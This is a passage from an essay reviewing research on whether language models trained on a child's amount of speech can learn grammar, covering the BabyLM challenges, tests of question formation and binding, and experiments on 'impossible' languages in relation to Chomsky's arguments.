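|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES | 78.3% | 0.24 | 58.4% | 0.14 |
| TinyDialogues | 78.5% | 0.42 | 78.5% | 0.27 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 | 60.8% | 0.34 |
| Subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 | 62.6% | 0.20 |
| BabyLM mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 | 59.4% | 0.30 |

Both networks did worst on meaning when trained on real speech to children. RoBERTa also did worst on grammar with this data, while GPT-2 did as well on grammar as when trained on Wikipedia.

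Feng and colleagues also tested whether the order of the speech helps, since adults speak more simply to younger children. GPT-2 scored 75.6% on grammar when trained on conversations ordered from the youngest children to the oldest, 77.6% in the reverse order and 76.9% in random order. Shuffling the utterances within each CHILDES conversation lowered scores somewhat, mainly on word meaning. They conclude that children's ability to learn from less language probably comes from how they learn and not from better data.

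That conclusion is reasonable for the text of child-directed speech, but a transcript leaves out most of what Frank had in mind. The networks were trained without the sight of the cup, the tone of voice or any replies to what they produced. A network could also solve some of Zorro's items by shortcuts. About 90% of the CHILDES material comes from children aged two to five, so it contains little of the longer speech that older children hear.

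Later studies largely support this result. Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025), in *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, trained causal and masked models on either child-directed language or Wikipedia in English, French and German, then tested them on three sets of minimal pairs. The Wikipedia models did better in most cases. A model may fail an item because its training text rarely contained the words, so they also built a test that controls for word frequency. Child-directed language still gave no advantage in syntax.

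*Learning from Child-Directed Speech in Two-Language Scenarios* (2026) found that adding Wikipedia text to child-directed speech improved French and English models on tasks that depend on meaning. In French, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 28% to 60%. *Baby Scale* (2026) used transcripts of videos from children aged 6 to 36 months. Grammar scores rose acceptably with more data, but scores on meaning and knowledge of the world rose more slowly than with synthetic text. Results varied substantially from one child's data to another's. Talk to toddlers is mostly about what is in front of them, which may be why a network that reads only the words learns less from it about the world than about grammar.

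### What the extra text teaches

Kodner and colleagues infer from the gap that GPT and a child solve different learning problems, because a learning problem includes the data the learner gets. GPT-3's fluency therefore cannot show that a network could learn English from the input a child gets.

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, but it may not have needed that many to learn grammar. Piantadosi suspects that models use most of the text to learn meaning and facts about the world, which children also learn by other means. Kodner and colleagues contrast GPT-4 with young adults who pass the LSAT, the American law school admission test, without having read trillions of sentences. That comparison concerns reasoning and knowledge at least as much as grammar.

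Piantadosi's main evidence comes from *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020). The paper compared RoBERTa models trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words with the standard version, trained on about 30 billion. To measure what the models had learned, it used probes, BLiMP's minimal pairs and SuperGLUE, a set of practical tasks such as answering questions about a passage.

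In the probing tests, the models made about 90% of their improvement on syntax within the first 10 million words. On BLiMP, models trained on 100 million words scored within 9 percentage points of people, and training on 300 times as much text added only 6 points. The models had mostly learned agreement by 10 million words but needed up to 100 million for questions, relative clauses and islands.

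The models acquired knowledge of the world late. One probing task used sentences like *The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large*, where working out what *it* refers to requires knowing about trophies and suitcases. Performance on this task rose significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. On most SuperGLUE tasks, scores improved fastest after a billion words and were still rising at 30 billion. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people acquire common sense mainly from sources other than language, so a model that learns only from text should need far more of it.

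Piantadosi complained that no critic who raised the data gap had engaged with this hypothesis. Kodner and colleagues do dispute the evidence, because they found shortcuts in BLiMP. Their objection does not apply directly to the probes, which Zhang and colleagues checked against untrained networks. However, a probe cannot show that a network uses the information it contains.

The choice of data sizes is a separate problem. Kodner and colleagues note that English-speaking children acquire inflection, agreement and many major constructions within three or four years, after hearing about a third of the 100 million words that some researchers treat as a child's input. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) points out that earlier studies, including Zhang and colleagues', either skipped the range from 10 to 50 million words or relied on text for adults. Zhang and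 colleagues did both. Their models learned from Wikipedia and self-published books, and their results at 10 million and 100 million words reveal little about how models perform with the amount of language those children have heard.

Other experiments mostly support an early plateau for grammar. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison in which GPT-2 trained on 42 million words did roughly as well on a syntax test as a similar model trained on 100 times as much. Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021), in *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, found that RoBERTa models encoded more syntactic information when trained on more text, but did not always do better across syntactic phenomena.

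Even the finding that practical skills need billions of words has a counterexample. Colin Raffel and colleagues found that, on tests of these skills, models trained on about 500 million words could match models trained on 34 billion. All their models processed the same total number of tokens, so those with less text repeated it many times. Zhang and colleagues infer that the number of passes may matter more than the amount of distinct text. This complicates any comparison with children, who hear most sentences once. Bazin and colleagues report that most of the child-scale models they reviewed went through their data three to ten times, so a model with 100 million words of text could process as many as a billion.

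Another 2020 study by Warstadt and several of the same researchers poses the most serious difficulty for Piantadosi's reading. They gave RoBERTa models classification tasks whose examples fitted both a grammatical feature and a superficial one, then tested which feature the models had relied on. The models could detect grammatical features after relatively little training text, but needed orders of magnitude more to prefer them to superficial ones. A model trained on as many words as a child hears might therefore represent sentence structure but still rely on word order for new sentences.

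## Models trained on a child's amount of language

In 2023, Piantadosi expected that small changes to the architecture would let networks learn from as little language as a child does. But Kodner and colleagues expected that the field would not pursue the problem, and that any success would show that the models had strong built-in biases.

### The BabyLM Challenge

The largest effort of this kind is the BabyLM Challenge, announced in December 2022, before either prediction. In its two main tracks, teams train a model from scratch on up to 10 million or 100 million English words, and the organisers compare the models on a common set of tests. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, equate 10 million words with the first two to five years of a child's input. They got 100 million by rounding up the number of words a twelve-year-old has heard, so only the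 smaller limit corresponds to the years when children acquire most of their grammar.

The first edition, in 2023, drew 31 papers. ELC-BERT won with a masked language model in which each layer receives a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winning models outperformed Llama 2, which Meta had trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried training their models on simple text first and harder text later, which brought little or no improvement.

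In the 2024 BabyLM Challenge, teams could choose their own training text. GPT-BERT won by combining causal and masked training in one network. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) also describes a new track for models that learn from pictures as well as text, in which no entry beat the organisers' baselines. This result does not support the idea that sight explains why children need fewer words, although captioned photographs are a poor substitute for what a toddler sees. Average scores also rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training, so models with the same word limit did not learn under equal conditions.

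The 2025 edition limited every model to ten passes over its text. AMLM won among the 10-million-word models on the language-processing tests. As training went on, it increasingly hid the words it still predicted badly. At 100 million words, Bazin and colleagues list Simple Diffusion, a relative of GPT-BERT that hides rare words more often than common ones. The fourth edition, in 2026, keeps the ten-pass limit and adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

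Outside the competition, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, tried the kind of modest change Piantadosi had in mind. Their network, RecursiveGPT, passes each word through the same block 16 or 24 times, which adds computation without adding new parameters for every layer. In matched comparisons on BLiMP's minimal pairs, RecursiveGPT scored 71% and a standard transformer 69% when trained on 10 million words. With 100 million words, they scored 81% and 80%.

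| Model | BLiMP, 10 million words | BLiMP, 100 million words | Limit on passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, a plain causal model | 66% | 75% | ten |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 80% | 85% | none |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 81% | 86% | none |
| GPT-BERT, version for 2025 | 72% | 79% | ten |
| AMLM (10 million) and Simple Diffusion (100 million), 2025 | 71% | 77% | ten |
| RecursiveGPT, 2026 | 72% | 81% | ten |

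Human evaluators score about 90% on BLiMP individually and 96% combined. Zhang and colleagues found that RoBERTa, trained on 30 billion words, scores about 86%. The 2023 and 2024 winners reached the same level with 100 million words, so better design and training made up for a 300-fold difference in text. This is the best evidence for Piantadosi's prediction, although a model can solve some of BLiMP's items by shortcuts.

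The scores fell when the organisers limited the number of passes over the training text. Gülbahar and colleagues note that the original GPT-BERT went over its text more than ten times. The two versions of GPT-BERT are not strictly comparable, because Gülbahar and colleagues scored the later one as a purely causal model. Bazin and colleagues give two figures for GPT-BERT at 10 million words, 81% in their discussion and 71% in their table of scores, and the lower figure matches the 2025 version. Extra passes probably help masked models because each pass hides different words, which gives the model new words to predict. The standard causal models that Gülbahar and colleagues trained for extra passes performed worse.

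### Learning to form questions

BLiMP covers grammar broadly, but the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument depends on a few rules, above all the one for questions. In *How Poor Is the Stimulus?* (2023), Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM on just under ten million words of CHILDES. They then tested which rule the networks used to turn statements into questions. Bazin and colleagues illustrate the test with the statement *Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike*:

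- Hierarchical: *Does Mary who doesn't like her car like her bike?*
- Linear: *Doesn't Mary who like her car does like her bike?*

The two rules predict different first words, so a researcher only has to check whether the network gives a higher probability to *does* or *doesn't* at the start of the question. The transformer followed the hierarchical rule in 26% of cases and the LSTM in 15%. Chance would be 50%, so both networks followed the linear rule, which children avoid, more often than guessing would predict.

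Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers on the same data that had led McCoy and colleagues' networks to the linear rule, but with a different training objective, and the transformers learned the hierarchical rule. McCoy's networks received a statement and had to produce the question, so training corrected only their errors in the question. Ahuja's transformers had to predict all of the text, including the statements, which contain indirect evidence for the hierarchical rule. For example, a network that can make each verb agree with its subject also has the information it needs to find the verb of the main clause. Futrell and Mahowald connect the result with Bayesian learning from indirect evidence.

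However, Yedetore's networks also learned by predicting the next word, and they still tended toward the linear rule, so that objective is not sufficient. The training text could explain the difference, because Ahuja and colleagues used artificial sentences, while speech to small children is full of fragments. Other researchers have had better results by training for much longer, adding more complex sentences, or giving the network information about meaning. According to *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, most of these successes relied on synthetic data, so it is unclear how much they reveal about children.

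### Four rules that children rarely hear demonstrated

Xiulin Yang and colleagues wrote that paper to test several such rules together at the scale of a child's input. Their test set, PoSH-Bench, has 4,500 minimal pairs on four phenomena:

- question formation, as in *Will the man who the boy did see leave?* against *Did the man who the boy see will leave?*;
- islands;
- binding, meaning the choice between words like *himself* and *herself*; and
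- the contraction of *want to*, which English allows in *When do you wanna laugh?* but not in *Who do you wanna laugh?*

Yang and colleagues built training sets of 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three quarters of them transcribed speech. They also made versions without the sentences that directly demonstrate the correct rules. These sentences make up only 0.22% of the corpus for question formation and 0.067% for binding. A network that learns the rules from the filtered versions must be relying on indirect evidence.

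The table gives the transformers' accuracy on each phenomenon. It also gives the accuracy of GPT-2, which has the same design but learned from 40 gigabytes of text, and results from earlier studies of children. The lower figure for children comes from younger groups and the higher from older groups, all aged between three and six and a half.

| Phenomenon | 10 million words, direct evidence removed | 50 million words, direct evidence removed | 100 million words, nothing removed | GPT-2 | Children |
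|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 55.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 78.7% | 38% to 80% |
| Binding | 52.8% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 77.5% | 57.5% to 89.4% |
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 95.1% | 55.3% to 92.5% |
| *Wanna* | 77.7% | 84.9% | 92.1% | 43.6% | not reported |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored over 90% in each of the nine subcategories, so a model trained on enough text can pass the test. GPT-2 did badly on *wanna*, probably because people seldom write the word.

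Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn such rules from 10 million words without direct evidence, because all four scores at that size are significantly above 50%. This overstates the result for question formation, where the transformer scored only 55.7% and accuracy fell as the training text grew. Yang and colleagues also tested a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of short word sequences and cannot represent clauses. Trained on the same 10 million words, it scored 60.7% on questions, better than the transformer, and 77.4% on *wanna*, about the same. Accuracy above 50% on these two phenomena is therefore not evidence that a model has learned hierarchical structure.

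The results for islands and binding are stronger. On binding, the 5-gram model never scored above 46% with the filtered text, whereas the transformer improved to 65% with 50 million words. Restoring the direct evidence made no consistent difference, so a natural supply of the crucial sentences does not make up for what the networks lack. With 50 million words, for instance, the transformer scored 54.1% on questions when the training text contained such sentences and 53.8% when it did not.

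The children's tasks were to produce questions or act out sentences, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the models'. Even so, children improved from 38% to 80% on questions before the age of six, while no transformer trained on at most 100 million words did much better than chance on clauses like *who the boy did see*.

In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues gave a small transformer three different biases before or during training on 10 million words. The first was practice on strings of matching brackets, which are nested in the way that phrases are. The second was strongly syntactic. An automatic parser analysed every training sentence, and the training pushed the network to pay more attention to words that were close in the tree. The third imitated a young child's limited memory by reducing the attention that the network paid to distant words. The weight on a word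 *d* positions back was multiplied by

exp(−0.6ᵗ · d),

where *t* counts the passes over the text. On the first pass, with *t* = 1, a word ten positions back keeps about 0.25% of its weight. By the tenth it keeps 94%, and the restriction has almost disappeared.

The syntactic bias helped most on BLiMP and two other broad tests, followed by the memory limit. On PoSH-Bench the differences were smaller and less consistent. The syntactic bias improved results on questions and binding but not on islands, which benefited from bracket practice combined with the memory limit. Improvement on a broad test therefore need not extend to the rules in dispute. The experiment covered only one small network and one set of training settings, so a bias that didn't help here might help in other models.

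### How childlike the training is

Bazin and colleagues reviewed this research in September 2026 and found no agreed standard for a "developmentally realistic" corpus. Only about 10% of GPT-BERT's training text in 2024 was speech directed at children. Two thirds came from educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection that another language model wrote. AMLM's training text in 2025 contained no speech to children. Such speech made up 40% of Yang and colleagues' 10-million-word corpus but 18% of their 50-million-word corpus, because transcripts are scarce. Researchers also commonly treat all of CHILDES as speech to children, although much of it is speech by children.

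Repeated training on the same text is also a problem. The organisers of the first two editions defended allowing unlimited passes by arguing that people can keep learning from what they remember hearing. Bazin and colleagues object that this assumes a lot about how children acquire syntax, without justification. People do replay some experiences in memory, but nobody has shown that a child replays several years of conversation ten times, word for word.

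A third problem is that the most successful models are masked, so they use words that a listener would not have heard yet. They are also not built to produce sentences, which children learn to do. Causal models are closer to people in both respects and predict reading times and brain activity well, but they score lower on BLiMP.

Bazin and colleagues found that making the text more childlike has no consistent effect on the scores. GPT-2 models scored 61% on BLiMP whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of CHILDES or of Wikipedia. They infer that networks and children learn by different computations, since a good model of a child should respond to the conditions in which children learn. This inference is weaker than it looks, because the experiments changed only the words and not the rest of a child's learning environment.

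Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, tried to restore part of this setting. They trained a causal model on 10 million words of three-turn exchanges from CHILDES, labelled by speaker. It scored 56% on the grammar benchmark BLiMP, against 72% for a baseline model. It scored 64% at telling a child's real reply from a random one, against 58% for the baseline, and further training on that choice raised its score to 68%. Neither this extra training nor rewards for replies that resembled those of a larger model playing a well-spoken child improved its grammar. These rewards are still only a rough approximation of a parent who wants to know what the child means.

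Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results do not refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, because no model trained on a child's amount of text performs consistently at a human level. They add that the results do not prove that a language-specific endowment is necessary either. They compare the models with adults, and justify this by citing studies in which five-year-olds process syntax much as adults do. This standard may be slightly too strict for BLiMP, because its makers kept only sentence pairs on which people largely agreed. The choice of standard hardly matters for question formation, where the models also perform far below the older children.

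### Languages other than English

A general claim about how children learn language needs evidence from more than English. *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025) provides child-oriented text in 45 languages, 22 of them Indo-European. Nine languages have the equivalent of 100 million English words, 15 have 10 million and 21 have one million. Comparing word counts directly would be misleading, since one Turkish word can express what takes several in English, so the paper adjusts the amount of text by how many bytes each language needs for the same content.

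The collection includes transcripts of children's conversations, school materials, children's books and subtitles, but no text written by language models. For 16 languages the team had only general multilingual sources. Where child-oriented text ran out, the team made up the rest mainly with film subtitles. Dutch is part of the 2026 challenge, but its collection contains very little transcribed speech, according to Bazin and colleagues. The test that covers the most languages deals only with subject-verb agreement, so most languages have no counterpart to PoSH-Bench.

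Results so far are mixed on whether training on speech to children helps models learn syntax. Suchir Salhan and colleagues (2024) trained models on such speech in five languages, including Japanese and Chinese, and ordered the training data in a way inspired by child development. Padovani and colleagues report that these models beat ones trained on Wikipedia by over 10% on syntactic minimal pairs. In German, however, Bastian Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on data imitating the mix of constructions in speech to children did worse on syntax than models trained on books.

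*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 18 teams trained models on at most 102 million Chinese words. The winner, BabyDragon, went over its training text 60 times. That text included 6.76 million words of inserted facts about Chinese characters and their pronunciation, and grammar examples that a program generated by rule. BabyDragon won largely through its knowledge of written characters, which children acquire years after they learn to speak. On the language understanding track, which includes grammatical minimal pairs, it scored 60.0 and the best entry scored 61.0. A Chinese BERT trained on a much larger corpus scored 66.0, and Qwen3-0.6B, a small modern model, scored 57.8.

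Futrell and Mahowald would be very surprised if general-purpose networks could learn English but could not, even in principle, learn other languages, since children everywhere learn their languages on roughly similar timescales. This is a reasonable expectation about what networks can learn, but it does not predict how many words of Chinese or Turkish they would need.

### Which prediction fared better

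University researchers have pursued the problem, contrary to what Kodner and colleagues expected. The BabyLM Challenge is in its fourth edition and has inspired a Chinese counterpart. Futrell and Mahowald estimate that training one of these small models at home uses about 36 cents' worth of electricity. Commercial developers, by contrast, have trained on ever more text.

Kodner and colleagues' other prediction, about built-in bias, has not held up well in its strong form. The BabyLM winners improved by combining layers differently, mixing two training objectives and choosing which words to hide. None of these changes contains a rule of grammar or a category like noun or clause. If they count as "non-trivial structural priors", so does nearly any good engineering. However, the most explicitly syntactic of Yang and colleagues' three biases raised scores on the broad tests the most, as Kodner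 and colleagues would expect.

Piantadosi's prediction has come true for broad tests of models trained on 100 million words, but not for the rules at the centre of the dispute or for the amount of language a four-year-old has heard. Small changes have raised BLiMP scores by ten points or more over a plain GPT-2, but no reported model trained on the speech that children hear has learned the rule for forming questions.

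A decisive experiment would train networks on 10 to 50 million words, mostly speech, and present each sentence once or repeat it only as often as evidence about human memory supports. Researchers would train pairs of networks that differ only in one bias, which would be specific to syntax in one network and useful for many kinds of sequence in the other. They would check beforehand, using ambiguous data, which generalization each network tends to learn. They would give the same test items to the networks and to children of several ages, and discard any item that a 5-gram model can solve. They would repeat the experiment in languages that form questions differently from English.

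If the network with the general bias then matched the children's progress, that would refute the claim that learners need an inborn bias specific to language. If only the syntactic network did, Kodner and colleagues would have their best evidence yet, though someone could still propose testing another general bias.

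## Whether models learn languages that humans could not

Chomsky also objects that neural networks can learn languages that no child could. In a message that the psychologist Gary Marcus printed in the May 2022 essay *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3*, he compares GPT-3 to a two-word theory of physics, "Anything goes". He wrote that such a theory would accommodate every law of nature, known or unknown, and everything impossible as well, and that GPT-3 would do just as well, or even better, if its 45 terabytes of training text came from impossible languages. A theory has to explain both what occurs and what does not ("Why this? Why not that?"), and one that rules nothing out cannot explain the second.

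An impossible language is one built on rules that, by hypothesis, no human could acquire in the normal way. The linguist Andrea Moro's criterion is that a word's position in the sequence rigidly determines which words depend on each other. A language that put its negative word third in every sentence, whatever the sentence was about, would qualify. With this notion in place, the objection runs:

1. Humans cannot acquire impossible languages in the normal way.
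2. Language models learn impossible languages as well as real ones.
3. A learner that treats the two alike cannot explain why human languages are the way they are.
4. So language models reveal nothing about the human capacity for language.

Dismissing the models because they learn too well sounds contradictory at first, as Quanta Magazine (2025) remarked. But Chomsky and his co-authors stated the second premise in absolute terms in their *New York Times* essay, writing that ChatGPT and similar programs learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility" and are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible".

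### People and impossible rules

*Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) cites, for the first premise, a brain-scanning study that Mariacristina Musso, Moro and others published in 2003. The researchers taught adult German speakers real rules of Italian or Japanese, along with made-up rules that used the same vocabulary but ignored phrase structure. In the made-up Italian, for example, the word for "not" always came after the third word of the sentence. Activity in Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that neuroscientists have long linked to grammar, rose as the participants learned the real rules but not as they learned the made-up ones.

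Their performance, as Futrell and Mahowald stress, showed no such divide. People therefore seem able to learn impossible rules. Defenders of the first premise can reply that people learn such rules as they would learn a code, using general problem-solving rather than the language faculty. The scans are consistent with this reply, but it changes the premise from a claim about whether people can learn these rules to a claim about how they learn them. A fair test of a language model would then also have to examine how the model learns.

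The study is also limited as evidence about children because its participants were adults learning a handful of rules in a foreign language. Kallini and Potts (2025) point out in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* that the languages participants already speak inevitably influence experiments with artificial languages. According to a Nature Neuroscience press release, Marcus and colleagues, who wrote a commentary for the journal, saw several important issues to settle before anyone could call Broca's area the seat of Universal Grammar.

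An earlier behavioural study points the other way. In 1993 Neil Smith and colleagues taught two languages to Christopher, a man with an extraordinary gift for languages and impaired general abilities. They taught him Berber, a North African language, and Epun, a language they had invented with impossible rules. They expected that his gift would not help him learn Epun. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) recounts that neither Christopher nor the comparison groups learned the rules that ignored structure. But Christopher also struggled with rules that respected structure but were impossible for other reasons, such as one that formed negative sentences by putting the verb first, without a negative word.

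Kallini and Potts call it deeply unethical to raise children on an impossible language, so nobody can settle the matter that way. The first premise therefore rests mainly on the fact that linguists have found no counting rules in the languages they have described. This is good evidence that something keeps such rules out, but it doesn't show what that something is.

### A marker four words after the verb

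The second premise is easier to test, because researchers can train a network on any language without ethical objections. Yet when Chomsky and his allies made the claim, they cited only one experiment, by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers (2020). It showed that recurrent networks could learn subject-verb agreement very accurately from partly reversed sentences and from text with a scrambled vocabulary. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou, Futrell, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim on transformers.

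They started from the English text of the BabyLM challenge and altered every sentence by rule. One set of rules moves the ending of the verb. In *He cleans his very messy bookshelf*, the *-s* shows that the subject is singular. Kallini and colleagues removed the ending and put a separate marker in its place, S for singular or P for plural, in one of three positions:

- Directly after the verb: *He clean S his very messy bookshelf.*
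- Four words after the verb: *He clean his very messy bookshelf S.*
- Four tokens after the verb: *He clean his very messy books S helf.*

The first version differs only slightly from English and serves as the control. In the second, a speaker has to count four words after the verb (*his*, *very*, *messy*, *bookshelf*) and then say the marker. The result looks almost natural here because the fourth word happens to end a phrase. But *He cleans it with a big red broom* becomes *He clean it with a big S red broom*, with the marker in the middle of a phrase that has nothing to do with the subject. The third version is based on counting tokens, the pieces of words that the network reads. GPT-2 splits *bookshelf* into three tokens, so the marker ends up inside the word.

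Other rules rearrange the whole sentence. The study applied them to tokens, but the examples here move whole words so that they stay readable.

| Rule | Example | How GPT-2 did |
|---|---|---|
| A new random order for every sentence | *messy he very cleans bookshelf his* | Worst |
| One arbitrary order for all sentences of the same length | *very his he bookshelf cleans messy* | Second worst |
| One fixed reordering within every group of 3, 5 or 10 tokens | *his he cleans bookshelf very messy* | Better, the smaller the group |
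| Every other word first, then the rest | *he his messy cleans very bookshelf* | Close to English |
| Full reversal | *bookshelf messy very his cleans he* | Fairly close to its control |
| Reversal after a marker at a random point | *he cleans his R bookshelf messy very* | Slightly better than full reversal |
| Verb marker four words or tokens late | *he clean his very messy bookshelf S* | Very close to its control |

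Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from scratch five times on each language, with different random starting points. At intervals during training, they measured its perplexity on 10,000 new sentences in the same language. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average penalty per token in bits, so an average penalty of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, the same uncertainty as choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The controls had the lowest perplexity throughout, although Kallini and colleagues call the differences for the verb markers "quite minimal".

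They therefore looked at the markers alone. GPT-2 predicted the marker best when it came directly after the verb, and its surprisal at a missing marker was also highest there. It did worse when it had to count tokens and worse still when it had to count words. So it learned the counting rules, but less well than the natural one.

A third experiment examined how the models do this. The researchers ran each model on two sentence beginnings that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, copied part of the internal state from the plural run into the singular one, and checked whether the model now preferred P to S. In all three languages, the information about number stayed at the subject's position until about the third layer and then moved to the last token before the marker. The control model reached nearly 100% on this test after about 1,500 training steps, earlier than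 the other two.

Musso's participants performed similarly on real and made-up rules, but scans showed that their brains responded differently to the two. GPT-2 performed somewhat differently on them but used the same internal pathway for both, which is awkward for anyone who wants it to resemble people. The comparison is loose, because blood flow is a much cruder measure than an intervention on a network and because subject agreement is an ordinary hierarchical rule in all three languages.

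### How large a gap counts

Kallini and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 "struggles to learn impossible languages". Bowers and Mitchell (2025) disagree in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, saying that only two of the languages were hard to learn. One was the random shuffle, which has no structure to learn. The other used a fixed shuffle for each sentence length, so the model in effect had to learn a separate random language for every length. Any learner would find both languages difficult, so in their view the result has no bearing on Chomsky's point. Futrell and Mahowald reply that this misdescribes the findings, because every impossible variant was harder to learn than its control.

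Both descriptions fit the same curves, and the disagreement is about whether a small gap matters. A learner that knows which eight words a sentence contains but not their order faces 8! = 40,320 possible orders, or about 15 bits of uncertainty. English grammar removes most of that uncertainty. When the words are shuffled at random, no learner can reduce it, so high perplexity reflects the language rather than the learner. Bowers and Mitchell are right to set this case aside.

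The remaining rules are reversible, so someone who knows the rule can recover the English sentence. An ideal predictor that knew the rule would do exactly as well on these languages as on English. Any remaining gap must come from the learner's difficulty in discovering or applying the rule, so Kallini and colleagues can justifiably infer that GPT-2 has a bias. They think it is related to the preference for information locality. That would explain why reversing the word order hurts performance so little, since every pair of words stays as far apart as before.

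But a model can be biased towards locality without being biased against counting, and generative linguists care most about the simple rules. A rule that puts a marker four words late is easy to state and, by hypothesis, impossible for a child to learn, but GPT-2 learned it almost as well as the control.

### What the comparison leaves out

The small gap may not measure the difficulty of counting. In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, Hunter (2024) objects that the verb-marker experiment changed two things at once. In the control, the marker is next to the verb, while in the other languages it is some distance away and placed by counting. A learner that had difficulty with any distant marker, whether or not it was placed by counting, would produce the same result.

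Linguists find something else striking. Among dependencies between distant words, patterns that follow phrases and defeat any description by counting are everywhere, Hunter writes, and the reverse is "unheard of". To see whether a model shares this asymmetry, a researcher has to compare two distant markers, one placed by counting and the other by phrase. Hunter suggests putting the second marker after the verb's object:

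| Four words after the verb | After the object |
|---|---|
| *He clean his very messy bookshelf S* | *He clean his very messy bookshelf S* |
| *He clean the bookshelf with glee S* | *He clean the bookshelf S with glee* |
| *He clean it with a big S red broom* | *He clean it S with a big red broom* |
| *He clean the bookshelf that is S messy* | *He clean the bookshelf that is messy S* |

If GPT-2 learned the right-hand language more easily, it would show the same asymmetry as humans. Building the training text is the hard part, because a program would have to find the end of the object in every sentence, linguists disagree about some of the analyses, and sentences without a suitable phrase would have to be removed.

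Hunter's alternative keeps the original control but counts from a different place, the position before the verb where words like *will* stand, as in *He will always clean his messy bookshelf*. Putting the marker four words after that position would give *He always clean his messy S bookshelf*, while the control would be *He always clean S his messy bookshelf*. This version is easier to build because finding the place for *will* is less controversial. But the control's marker would always follow a verb, while the other marker would follow words of all kinds, which could make the control more predictable for reasons unrelated to phrases.

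Hunter claims only that the original experiment "leave[s] the issue untouched", and does not predict what a model would do in either comparison. The argument is persuasive for the verb markers, but it does not affect the conclusion that GPT-2 has some biases, because the reordered languages support that conclusion independently. Kallini and Potts have since accepted that constituent structure matters here and proposed Hunter's pairs as test cases.

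### Beyond English

In 2025 Xiulin Yang and colleagues, the group behind PoSH-Bench, applied the same approach to several languages besides English. Kallini and Potts read the results as confirming that models learn real languages more efficiently than impossible ones. Bowers and Mitchell note that the models again learned several impossible languages easily, and that the difficult ones were the shuffled languages.

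Another 2025 study, by Tianyang Xu and colleagues, tested models on languages that are implausible but not impossible. Their word orders go against strong tendencies across the world's languages, but a child might still be able to learn them. The models struggled with some of these languages and had no trouble with others. Xu and colleagues warned that errors introduced while altering the text might explain some or all of the difficulty. Even without such errors, the results would be only indirect evidence about Chomsky's claim, because word-order tendencies can also arise from the demands of communication or from history.

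The result most favourable to Chomsky comes from *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025). They trained GPT-2 on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of nine languages: Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. They altered each language in six ways. Four resembled the shuffles and reversals above, and a fifth put a marker three tokens after every verb. The sixth swapped the first and third words of every sentence, so that *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* became *Ideas green colorless sleep furiously*.

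That makes 54 comparisons between a real language and an impossible variant. The model did better on the real language in 28 of them, almost exactly what chance would give (p = 0.892), and most of the learning curves nearly coincided. The results varied by rule, though. When the rule exchanged neighbouring tokens throughout the sentence, the model did better on the real version of eight of the nine languages, which would happen by chance about once in fifty tries. When the rule reversed the sentence or swapped the first and third words, the model did better on the real version of only two of the nine.

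In a second test, Ziv and colleagues found that the real languages did not form a group separate from the impossible ones. Russian and Italian, along with all their variants, were harder for GPT-2 than every impossible variant of the other seven languages. This test is less telling than the first because they gave every language the same vocabulary size, which they acknowledge may have put languages with many inflected forms at a disadvantage.

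The main result has its own weaknesses. Each data set apparently had only one training run, since the project took about 81 hours of computing at an hour per run, and nine languages with six altered versions and three controls each make 81 data sets. When two curves nearly coincide, luck may determine which is lower in a single run. The score of 28 out of 54 therefore shows that GPT-2 has no large, general preference for real languages, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The marker rule also has the flaw that Hunter identified, because its control puts the marker directly after the verb. Ziv and colleagues also left out the gradual increase in learning rate that Kallini and colleagues had used. They concede that such choices could have changed the result, but argue that a method for explaining the world's languages shouldn't depend on them.

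Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, expected to confirm Chomsky's claim but got mixed results. They trained GPT-2 small and LSTMs on simple generated sentences and on BabyLM text. One altered version reversed every sentence. In another, the position of the negation depended on whether the number of words was odd or even. GPT-2 did worst on reversed text, where its loss (the average penalty for poor predictions) was up to 2.25 times as high as on natural text. The odd-even version was clearly harder for GPT-2 than natural English with the small data set, but the two were almost equally hard on BabyLM. The LSTMs performed about the same on all the versions.

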